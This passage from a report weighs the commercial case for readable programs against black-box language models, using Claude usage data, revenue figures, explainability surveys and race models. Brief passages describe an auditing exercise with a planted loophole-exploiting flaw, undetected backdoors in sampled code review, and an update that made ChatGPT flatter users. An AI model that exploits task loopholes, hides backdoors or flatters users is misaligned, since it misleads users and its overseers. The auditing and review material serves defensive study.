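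## Business tasks: general language models against fixed programs

A company may use a language model for hundreds of tasks, including some that nobody foresaw when it bought access, while a self-driving car has only one. The generality gap therefore matters more here than in chess or lending. How much business transparent artifacts could win depends largely on how much of the work is regular enough to put into a program.

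### What people use Claude for

For its June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to label what each conversation produced, both in ordinary chat and in Cowork, an agent for office work. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Grouped more broadly, about a third of outputs were conversational, about a third were written work such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth were code.

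A fixed program suits a task that keeps recurring in nearly the same form, because otherwise nobody recovers the cost of writing it. The input also has to arrive in a set format, such as a form or a table, and someone has to be able to check the results. For example, if a shop receives thousands of complaints about duplicate charges and customers enter their order number in a form, a short program can look up each order, check whether the shop charged the card twice, and send a refund. The program can't help a customer who writes that the second charge was for a gift that never came and that they would now like something else, but a language model can at least attempt an answer.

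Most explanations fail this test, since the questions vary and few of the answers are easy to check automatically. A program could produce some documents, such as a monthly sales report drawn from a database, but not others, such as a memo on whether to buy a competitor. Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment. Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. Programs are well suited to calculations, but a task that leaves little to judgment can still be unsuitable. In translation, the source text largely settles the answer, but the rules for translating it are extremely hard to write down.

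Companies that build Claude into their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, use it more repetitively than people on the Claude website do. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 28% of API traffic in August 2025 and 32% in November. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that they made up 33% in February 2026. On the website, the share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% between November and February. API users are also much more likely to have Claude complete a task without a person involved. They often use it for customer support with billing problems, and the shares of sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled between November and February.

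However, repeated requests in one category don't always involve the same problem. Anthropic sorts requests using a US government list of occupational tasks, and a single entry can cover many kinds of work. Two companies may both be fixing software errors without having any errors in common. Coding also makes up a growing share of the API traffic, and coding customers usually want a new program.

### A rough estimate

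The shares in the second column below come from Anthropic's June report, except the last row, which is the remainder. The other figures are estimates made for this report, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| What the conversation produces | Share of chat and Cowork use | Part a fixed program could take over | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, guidance and other conversation | 33% | 0% to 5% | 0% to 2% |
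| Documents, emails and other writing | 33% | 5% to 15% | 2% to 5% |
| Code and technical work | 17% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 2% |
| Everything else, including conversations with no clear output | 17% | 5% to 20% | 1% to 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 3% to 12% |

Code gets a low figure because a program that replaced Claude would itself have to write programs. The code Claude writes may well be transparent, but the customer still needs Claude to write the next program.

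If fixed programs could handle 10% to 50% of the API requests in the ten largest tasks and 5% to 20% of the rest, they could handle between 7% and 30% of all API requests. The range is wide mainly because Anthropic's categories don't show how similar the requests within them are.

The share of spending would probably be smaller, because the requests that suit a program tend to be cheap. Vendors usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Anthropic found that a typical explanation took about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while building an app took more than three times as many. Across types of output, the ones that left more to Claude's judgment also used more tokens. If s is the share of requests that a program could take over, and each of these costs a third as much as any other request, their share of spending is

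(s/3) / (s/3 + 1 − s)

With s between 7% and 30%, this gives about 2% to 13%.

The estimate comes from language model usage data, though, so it covers only work that people now give to a language model, which is a biased sample of business tasks. The tasks that suit programs best hardly appear in it. For example, few people ask Claude to run a payroll, because ordinary software has done that for decades. The data also don't show where a program could do something new, as AlphaEvolve's formula did in Google's data centres.

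Claude's users are also unusually likely to work in computing. About 30% of those who answered Anthropic's survey did, which is similar to computing's share of Claude use, but computing makes up only 4% of US jobs. A model with more casual users would presumably be used more for open-ended conversation and less for code.

### The money involved

Anthropic has disclosed its revenue because it plans to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the figures from its amended prospectus: $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $16.96 billion in the third, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). These are company figures from a filing with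 the US securities regulator, so they are more reliable than the estimates from unnamed sources often reported for private AI companies.

Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing but still very fast. Revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss.

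At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. If 2% to 13% of that came from work that fixed programs could do, they could replace roughly $1.5 billion to $9 billion of annual sales. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because it assumes that all of Anthropic's customers resemble its API users, which they don't. At the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic would make up a 13% loss in about a month.

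The same filing suggests that few large customers are cutting back. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers now spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Some may have replaced Claude with scripts for particular jobs, but increased spending on other uses has more than offset any savings.

### When a program pays for itself

Even where a program could do the work, somebody has to write and audit it. Leaving aside its running costs, which are usually tiny, a program is cheaper than the model if

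n × c > A / L

where n is the number of requests a year, c is what the model costs per request, A is the cost of writing and auditing the program, and L is the number of years it stays in use.

Suppose the shop with the duplicate charges pays 1 cent each time the model handles a complaint. A program that cost $30,000 to write and audit and lasted five years would cost $6,000 a year. The shop would need 600,000 complaints a year to justify that expense. Very few shops have that many, so most would keep the model, even though the task suits a program perfectly.

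Mistakes can change this comparison. If the model makes one more wrong refund decision per thousand complaints than the program, and each mistake costs $50 to fix, the extra mistakes add an average of 5 cents per complaint. The program then pays for itself at 100,000 complaints a year. The 5 cents saved counts as avoided losses (ΔL) in the inequality for a deployer's choice. For this shop, it is five times the saving on running costs, so reliability would be a stronger reason than price to switch to a program.

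Frontier models reduce the cost of writing the program, perhaps to almost nothing, but do less to reduce the cost of a human audit. Auditing therefore becomes a larger share of A, and small tasks remain uneconomic unless the business skips the audit.

### Paying for a slightly stronger model

The closest evidence on how much buyers care about a modest difference in ability comes from competition between closed models, which customers can use only through the companies that control them, and open models, which anyone can download and run.

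Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied purchases on OpenRouter, a website where customers can easily switch between models from many suppliers. The site handles about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Yet the open models routinely reached at least 90% of the closed models' performance at much lower prices, ITPro reports.

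These shares imply that a closed-model token cost about six times as much as an open-model token on average (96/80 divided by 4/20). Most customers paid the higher price on a site where switching was easy, and Nagle thought the site's users were more willing than most to try open models.

The last 10% of performance does not explain the whole sixfold difference. Nagle and Yue did not think a large performance gap explained the closed models' dominance. Some buyers may not have known about the alternatives, or may have stayed with a familiar brand. Others may have needed the extra performance, because a slightly higher error rate at each step can cause far more failures over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step jobs, while one that does so 97% of the time completes only 54%.

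The preference for closed models was not permanent either. In a later count on the same site, Tunguz, a technology investor, found that open models had 69.1% of the tokens among models that could be classed as open or closed. He gives no revenue shares, but if closed tokens still cost six times as much as open ones, closed models would have taken about 73% of the money. Many buyers seem willing to use a slightly weaker model once it is good enough for the job, while still paying for the strongest models for other work.

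Anthropic's customers make a similar choice among Claude models. Opus, the strongest class in February 2026, also cost the most per token. Paying users of the Claude website chose it for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. API customers pay for each token, so they have more reason to save Opus for valuable work, and their choices varied more with the value of the task. For each extra $10 an hour that people earn for a task, Opus's share rose by 2.8 percentage points among API customers and 1.5 points on the website.

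Some people who do hard technical work value the strongest systems highly. A commentator at Interconnects, an AI newsletter, would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools. He argues that the best closed labs will keep an advantage because they design the model together with the software and computers that run it, while open models have to work in many different settings.

The comparison between open and closed models is only an analogy for transparent artifacts, because an open model is also a black box and accepts the same requests as a closed one. A customer who switches to an open model gets somewhat worse answers to everything, but loses little or no generality. The refund program may be more accurate than the best model on duplicate charges, but it can't do anything else. Moving to an open model may take an afternoon, while moving to a program requires specifying the task, testing the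 code and maintaining it.

Cheap open models may therefore hurt the prospects of transparent artifacts more than they help. If an open model made the same refund decisions at a sixth of the price, and both models made as few mistakes as the program, the shop would need 3.6 million complaints a year for the program to pay for itself, instead of 600,000.

### Small classifiers inside an agent

Some developers are moving decisions out of large models anyway, because the models are slow and expensive. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using software tools. At many steps it only has to choose from a fixed list, for example by picking the few tools it may need next from several hundred. Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) found in *TabAgent* that GPT-5.4 took 7.5 seconds to produce one such shortlist.

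Levy and colleagues replaced this step with a classifier. They recorded an agent's successful runs and turned them into a table in which each row paired a situation with one tool the agent might use. The columns held facts such as how many steps the agent had taken and whether the tool had appeared alongside others in similar runs, and a final column recorded whether the agent had used the tool. They then trained CatBoost, one of the boosted-tree programs that compete with scorecards in lending, to predict that final column. The trained classifier scores every tool in a new situation and shortlists those with the highest scores.

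On a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps, the classifier's shortlist of nine tools included essentially all the tools GPT-5.4 had used in its successful runs. The classifier took 99.96% less time, equivalent to cutting 7.5 seconds to about 3 milliseconds, and cost 99.9996% less per call. When Levy and colleagues added it to a working agent, the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

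For some other decisions, such as which model should handle a request, the classifier only tied with a fixed default, which is about the simplest transparent artifact possible. A language model that made the choice did worse.

The classifier is not transparent, because boosted trees are a black box. The table also includes text from the agent's reasoning, so a language model still writes part of the input. When the classifier's confidence is low, it passes the decision back to the large model. The resulting system costs far less but isn't much easier for people to read.

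A readable version may be possible. Levy and colleagues found that very different classifiers, from decision trees to large networks trained on tables, were about equally accurate given the same columns. All of them did badly with only the raw text of the task and the tools. This resembles Rudin's argument that the choice of method matters little once the inputs are meaningful and well prepared. But Levy and colleagues were trying to save time and money and did not aim for readability.

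A small language model with 8 billion parameters, trained specially for the task, was more accurate than the classifier on four of five apps, although each call cost between 100 and 10,000 times as much. A company whose agent handles valuable work might well pay that, since the classifier costs almost nothing per call and even 10,000 times as much can be a small sum.

### Software that models write

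Language models produce more ordinary software than any other kind of program. Computing tasks made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website in February 2026, and Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Much of this software runs without a language model once finished. Design-time use is therefore already normal commercial practice. Companies adopted it because it was useful, without any agreement to hold back their models.

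For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists at the company interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude, who described 100 internal tools they had built with AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that 80 of these tools automated work people had done by hand and 20 replaced software the businesses had bought. By that count, none took over work that a language model had been doing. Programs written by models are replacing manual work and purchased software, which is good for readable code but is little evidence of how well it would compete with a black-box model.

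The tools may not all be fixed programs, because some could send requests to Claude while they run. A sales dashboard doesn't need to do this. A sales representative at Anthropic used AI to build such a dashboard and a deal-tracking system in three to four hours, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. But one dental office in the interviews uses an AI agent to answer late-night phone calls. Callers can say anything, so a fixed program would have to send them through a menu, and some would hang up.

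### Code that nobody has time to read

The amount of new code is growing faster than the number of people who could read it. At Anthropic, commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. If each change took as long to review as before, an engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes would now need more than 20.

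*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention has become the bottleneck for Anthropic's agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. By August, agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did, and 19 times as many in research teams. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the agents still spent more time waiting for people than working, and that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

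Anthropic sells these agents and is an extreme case, so other companies probably have a milder version of the problem. But several of its customers also said they could not benefit from faster programming until code review and other human decisions sped up. One company tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate.

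People also take less part in writing the code, so they learn less about it. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, worked with more autonomy than chat or Cowork on 26 of 31 types of output. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had a single instruction. A programmer who gives one instruction has to read the code to get the fair idea of how it works that 13 rounds of discussion would have provided.

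Unread code meets the definition of transparent, since a competent person could read and check it, and engineers can trace and repair a fault once it appears. But safety proposals such as Skalse's need people to inspect a program before they rely on it, because reading it afterwards doesn't help if the first failure is a disaster.

Reading a sample is cheaper, and it works well for mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. Suppose reviewers read one change in ten and notice a particular fault half the time when they see it. They have a 5% chance of catching it in any one change. If the model makes the same mistake in 50 changes, the chance that they catch it at least once is

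1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Sampling would miss a backdoor in a single change 95% of the time. Skalse's scheme depends on excluding such faults, so sampling can't replace a full review of the code that matters.

Companies can reduce how much code auditors must read closely by separating the code that makes decisions from the rest. A shop's rule for granting refunds might take 20 lines, while the web page around it takes 5,000. An auditor could read the 20 lines closely and rely on tests for the rest, provided that the page can't issue a refund without applying the rule. Automatic proofs could help where somebody can state exactly what the program must do. Companies can also have a second model review the first one's code, but that model is another black box they have to trust.

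Competition also puts pressure on companies to skip reading their code, because a company that reads all of it will release later and spend more than a competitor that only runs tests. If auditing accounts for $20,000 of the refund program's $30,000 cost, skipping the audit lowers the break-even point from 600,000 complaints a year to 200,000, ignoring the cost of mistakes. Many more businesses would then replace the language model with a program that nobody had audited.

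## Whether buyers pay for explanations

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked on Twitter whether a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of cancer patients should be illegal if the alternative is a human surgeon who cures 80%. Most people would presumably prefer the better chance of a cure to an explanation. A patient who chose the human for the sake of an explanation would double their risk of not being cured, from 10% to 20%.

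Hinton's question makes the choice easier than it usually is. His patient knows both cure rates and can rely on them. A hospital has to estimate them from past cases, and reading a system is one way to find out whether it will fail on new ones. Hinton also compares an opaque AI with a human. The gap between an opaque AI and a readable one might be one percentage point instead of ten.

### What people say they want

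*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings showed no clear difference between AI that made the decision and AI that only gave advice. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of about 3.7.

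Another study varied details of an AI's decisions, such as whether the vaccines it allocated were scarce and how much was at stake. Its 84 participants rated explanations 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce. In a further study, 261 people gave explanations an average rating above 3.7 even when the AI was right 90% of the time.

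People could answer these questions without giving anything up. In their last two studies, Nussberger and colleagues used a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" AI that was not at all explainable to a "completely explainable" one that was not at all accurate. Zero was the middle, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. People had cared most about explanations when the stakes were high. High stakes also moved them further towards accuracy on the slider, though this shift was tiny in the larger sample.

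The overall preference for accuracy was mild. Going by the reported test statistics, the average in the larger sample was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the slider's midpoint, so many people probably leaned the other way. The ends of the slider were also unrealistic, because an AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself. A lender can't tell from these results whether its customers would accept a scorecard that is one point less accurate than a black box.

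Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe a more concrete test in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 members each met in Manchester and Coventry. They heard expert witnesses and discussed the evidence for five days, then voted on which of three systems to use for each of four decisions.

| Decision | Expert system: full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Random forest: partial explanation, as accurate as experts | Deep learning: no explanation, more accurate than experts |
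|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Screening job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The expert system is close to what Skalse proposed for medical advice, and it got one of the 72 votes on the two medical decisions. However, the organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, not to match real products. A readable system as accurate as the network would probably have done much better.

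Jurors wanted accuracy in medicine because it could save lives and free up doctors' time. One compared a transplant patient to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. In the other two cases, jurors thought an explanation could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the system. This difference makes sense because a rejected job applicant can take a course, while a patient can usually do little with the reason for a kidney match.

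But the people who want explanations often don't choose the system. Jurors favored a readable system most strongly in criminal justice, yet local authorities in the United States pay for COMPAS, a secret formula, when an equally accurate rule list is free. A defendant might value the rule list but has no say in the purchase.

### A waiting-room survey with the opposite result

Patients gave nearly the opposite answer in a much larger survey. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question offered a choice between AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose reasoning people could follow and AI with "a higher accuracy" whose reasoning they could not. About 70% chose the AI they could follow (80% in North America and 63%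 in Asia).

The wording probably explains much of the conflict with the juries. To get a full explanation, the British jurors had to accept a medical system worse than a human expert. The hospital patients had just read that the system was highly accurate, and were giving up an unstated amount of that accuracy. Many people may want the best possible diagnosis when the alternative is a poor one, but prefer an explanation when both systems seem good enough. The jurors had also spent days on the subject, while the patients filled in a form at the hospital and were not a random sample.

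Specialist surveys also find demand for explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a dermatology survey in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of patients' preferences and accuracy for 20.6%. About 42% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace an algorithm's steps.

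### Putting a price on an explanation

Choice experiments are better than ratings for estimating a premium because they make people trade one feature for another. Researchers show each participant a series of invented products that differ in accuracy, price and other features, and ask which they would choose. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much people value each feature.

Suppose raising accuracy from 80% to 95% adds 1.5 units of value, including an explanation adds 0.6, and cutting the price from €20 to €10 adds 0.9. The explanation is then worth about €6.70, or six points of accuracy. At the same price, most customers would prefer the readable product if it were only one point less accurate, as some scorecards are, but not if it were ten points less accurate.

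Researchers often report a feature's relative importance instead:

importance of a feature = its range of value / sum of the ranges for all features

In the example, accuracy has an importance of 1.5/3.0, or 50%, and the explanation has an importance of 20%. If the researchers had offered only products between 90% and 95% accurate, accuracy would add at most 0.5. Its importance would fall to 25% and the explanation's would rise to 30%, reversing the ranking even though nobody's preferences had changed. The dermatology percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy varied between the options.

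*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments on medical AI, covering 30 uses. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. Explainability came first in one study, of 300 people in South Africa, and last in another, of 396 patients in China.

The South African result looks less impressive because, according to the reviewers' list of what each study tested, that study did not include effectiveness as a feature. Ten other studies included both effectiveness and explainability, and explainability came first in none of them. Effectiveness came first in eight, and responsibility, meaning who answers for the decision, came first in the other two. Several experiments estimated a price for accuracy, at between 8 and 26 US cents for each extra percentage point.

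Outside medicine, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between personal AI assistants. Participants preferred an assistant that could explain itself, but minor costs were enough to cancel out the benefit. This suggests that buyers of a mass-market product would pay extra for explanations, but not much.

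Businesses might pay more for explanations than consumers would, since an employee may have to defend a decision to a manager or a regulator. Berger and von Garrel (2023), in *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, showed 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers ten sets of three offers for an internal chatbot. The most attractive combination was a chatbot that explained its conclusions, was 99% reliable and cost €450 per 1,000 requests. The same chatbot without explanations would have cost €375, so explanations added 20% to the price.

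Berger and von Garrel set that surcharge themselves. Their results suggest that these buyers would accept it, but don't show how much more they would pay. About half the participants accepted an offer in all ten rounds, and Berger and von Garrel concede that the prices may have been too low. The manufacturers could also get 99% reliability and full explanations in the same product, so they never had to choose between them.

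### From preferences to purchases

Nobody in these experiments spent any money. Berger and von Garrel warn that people may choose differently when a purchase is hypothetical. Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes because few AI products on the market differed mainly in how easy they were to interpret.

Actual purchases and deployments show little sign that buyers pay a large premium for explanations. Many lenders still use black-box models with explanations attached. Google's scheduling formula was readable, but it also performed better than the alternative, and BBVA made its readable copies of credit models for compliance reasons.

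Buyers who want reassurance can also get it in other ways. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between six pairs of visits, all at the same price. These features made people more likely to choose a visit:

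| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| Clinician present | 18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data, instead of no information about the data | 11.9 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1 points |
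| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues did not test explanations, so their results can't show whether patients would rank explanations above a clinician or FDA approval. But a company with a black-box model can offer everything in the table. In one of the Australian studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people would pay about $79 more for radiotherapy AI that assisted staff than for AI that worked alone. If patients mainly want somebody they trust to take responsibility, a doctor who can't understand the model may still satisfy them.

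The demand for explanations also depends on the outcome of the decision. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) studied several types, including counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been $2,000 lower. Researchers like this type, but ordinary users liked it only after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. A lender that approves most applicants would therefore have few customers who cared much about counterfactual explanations.

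### Do readable models change decisions?

An explanation that led to better decisions could be worth paying for even if customers did not ask for one. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment on an AI that recommended jokes. People who found it opaque avoided its recommendations even when they knew it was more accurate than humans, so some of its accuracy was wasted. A hospital could face the same problem if its doctors ignored a good black-box model.

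Microsoft researchers got a less encouraging result in a series of experiments published in 2021, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw a model that was a simple formula with two inputs, and others saw a model whose workings were hidden. Those who saw the formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But they did not follow its good estimates any more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to take in.

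Reading a model may still be useful, because the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, whereas Skalse's proposal relies on auditors who examine a program before anyone uses it. An auditor has time to check what the formula would do with an unusual apartment. But a company may find that showing customers the formula doesn't help them catch more errors.

### Amodei's business case

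Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known commercial argument for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that many financial and safety-critical businesses avoid modern AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He added that the obstacle is sometimes legal, as with mortgages, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He said Anthropic would therefore try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially where explanations are "at a premium", and invited competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

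Under Amodei's proposal, customers would still buy the network rather than a readable program that replaced it, but they would also get a better account of what the network does. Anthropic's researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to concepts people can recognise, and for circuits, which are groups of features that work together. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

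If frontier models could explain their outputs accurately enough, demand for transparent artifacts would fall. A bank, for example, would have less reason to buy a scorecard and would pay a smaller premium for the trust it offers.

Reliable explanations of a model's decisions are still some way off. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. By those figures, researchers had identified at most about 3% of the model's features, so an explanation of a mortgage decision could easily leave out the one that mattered. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

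Amodei's mortgage example also overstates the legal barrier. Lenders that use boosted trees already meet the duty to give reasons by attaching explanations to the model's decisions. The law would block a language model only if the lender could not produce acceptable reasons. Anthropic's sales have grown more than tenfold since Amodei wrote, even though customers still can't interpret its models. Explanations may yet persuade some banks and hospitals to buy.

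### Companies that sell understanding

Goodfire, an American start-up, sells interpretability to organisations that build or use neural networks. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) describes tools for checking a model before release, tracing a fault to its cause, editing the model, and learning from what the model has discovered. Goodfire gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI released the update although some of its testers had felt that something was off. Goodfire argues that better tools might have let OpenAI identify the specific fault behind that impression and fix it before release.

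Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, on Evo 2, a network trained on DNA. It has also worked with the Mayo Clinic on genomic medicine and with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on detecting personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI systems. So some organisations want to know what happens inside their networks, though these partnerships don't show how much they pay. None of the projects required a partner to give up its black-box model.

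Aleph Alpha, a German company, tried to sell explanations along with its language models. It marketed the models to governments and businesses as European, secure and explainable, and offered a tool that showed which parts of a text had most influenced an answer. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The company turned to software that helps customers use AI, including models made by others.

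Explainability probably did not cause this retreat. Aleph Alpha's models were ordinary neural networks, and its tool worked by suppressing parts of the input and measuring how the answer changed, so it should have reduced the models' ability little, if at all. The company was competing with American laboratories that had far more money for training. Its experience suggests that explanations did not attract enough customers to make up for that disadvantage. But Aleph Alpha also sold European control and security, so we cannot tell how much buyers valued the explanations alone.

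### The price of a readable language model

Making the network itself easier to read costs much more than adding a tool afterwards. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models they had trained with nearly all the connections between neurons set to zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes its role hard to isolate. With so few connections, the researchers could trace how a model did some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

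They estimated that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of roughly 10,000% to 100,000%, compared with about 1,000% for Stockfish's old formula. Part of the overhead probably comes from using chips designed for dense networks, so better hardware might reduce it. But few companies could afford even a tenth of the extra computing for a product they sell by the token.

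Guide Labs, another American start-up, claims a much smaller loss. In February 2026 it released a language model with 8 billion parameters that makes its predictions partly through concepts that people can name, so a user can see which concepts contributed to an answer. The company said the model had about 90% of the ability of comparable models. OpenAI and Guide Labs each measured their own work, but OpenAI estimated the computing needed for equal ability, while Guide Labs compared ability among models of similar size. The Guide Labs model is also less readable than a rule list, because it shows which concepts contributed to an answer but not every step behind it.

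A readable model with 90% of a black-box model's ability might still struggle to sell. Open models on OpenRouter came at least that close to closed ones in 2025, at much lower prices, yet earned little of the revenue. The readable model would need customers who valued explanations more than OpenRouter's customers valued a large discount. Some hospitals and banks might value them that much, especially for tasks that a model of this size already does well enough.

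### Who keeps the advantage?

A company can profit from understanding a model by giving customers explanations they need, by finding faults sooner, or by learning something new from the model. Only the explanations give customers a reason to prefer a product built on a readable model, but a black box with an added explanation may be enough for them, as it is for many lenders.

Finding faults sooner helps a model's owner, whether or not customers can understand how the model works. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A company that finds such a flaw before release can correct it and sell a safer model that is still a black box.

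Tools for repairing black-box networks can weaken the case for a transparent model. In the symptom-checking example, the court ruling left the readable version ahead by $11 million to $10 million, and $6 million of its benefits came from avoided losses. If new tools then let the company fix the faults in the network that caused half of those losses, the readable version would avoid only $3 million more in losses than the network. Its benefits would fall to $8 million, and the company would go back to the network. Patients would be better off than with the unrepaired network, but the service would no longer be readable.

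A developer can also learn science from a model's internals and still sell the model as a black box. Goodfire's researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activity inside Evo 2. If they discovered a new biological principle this way, scientists could write it down and test it without using the network again. Developers of Olah's microscope AI would also learn from a network this way, but they would never let it act. Goodfire's partners have accepted no such limit, so the Arc Institute can publish what it learns from Evo 2 and still offer the model to anyone who wants its predictions.

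## The frontier laboratories: the incentive to deploy the stronger model

Most buyers seem willing to pay only a little for explanations, so a laboratory that sold only readable programs would give up money it could earn from its frontier model. Stockfish's developers had to adopt a network before they could use one, but the laboratory already owns the black-box model because it needs that model to write the programs. It would therefore face a temptation that Stockfish's developers never had, since it could defect on any day by selling access to the model.

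Economists and computer scientists study this kind of temptation with models of technology races. The usual starting point for AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each deciding once how much safety to give up for speed. The wish to finish first makes teams skimp on safety, and adding teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's abilities, because they then take more risk.

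### A race between two companies

A newer version lets the companies react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed it for human players, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later used it to test language models. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Each company then earns the amount in this table:

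| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe development earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does, and it moves the company 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and if the two are tied, each gets 50.

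The cost of unsafe development comes only at the end. A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback is

q = p × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

where p is the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind runs no risk of a setback, however unsafe it was.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and each company sticks to one choice throughout. An unsafe company with a safe rival earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 plus the prize, or 121.6. If the maximum risk is 60%, it keeps that sum with a probability of 40%, so it can expect 48.6. The other cases work the same way:

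| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
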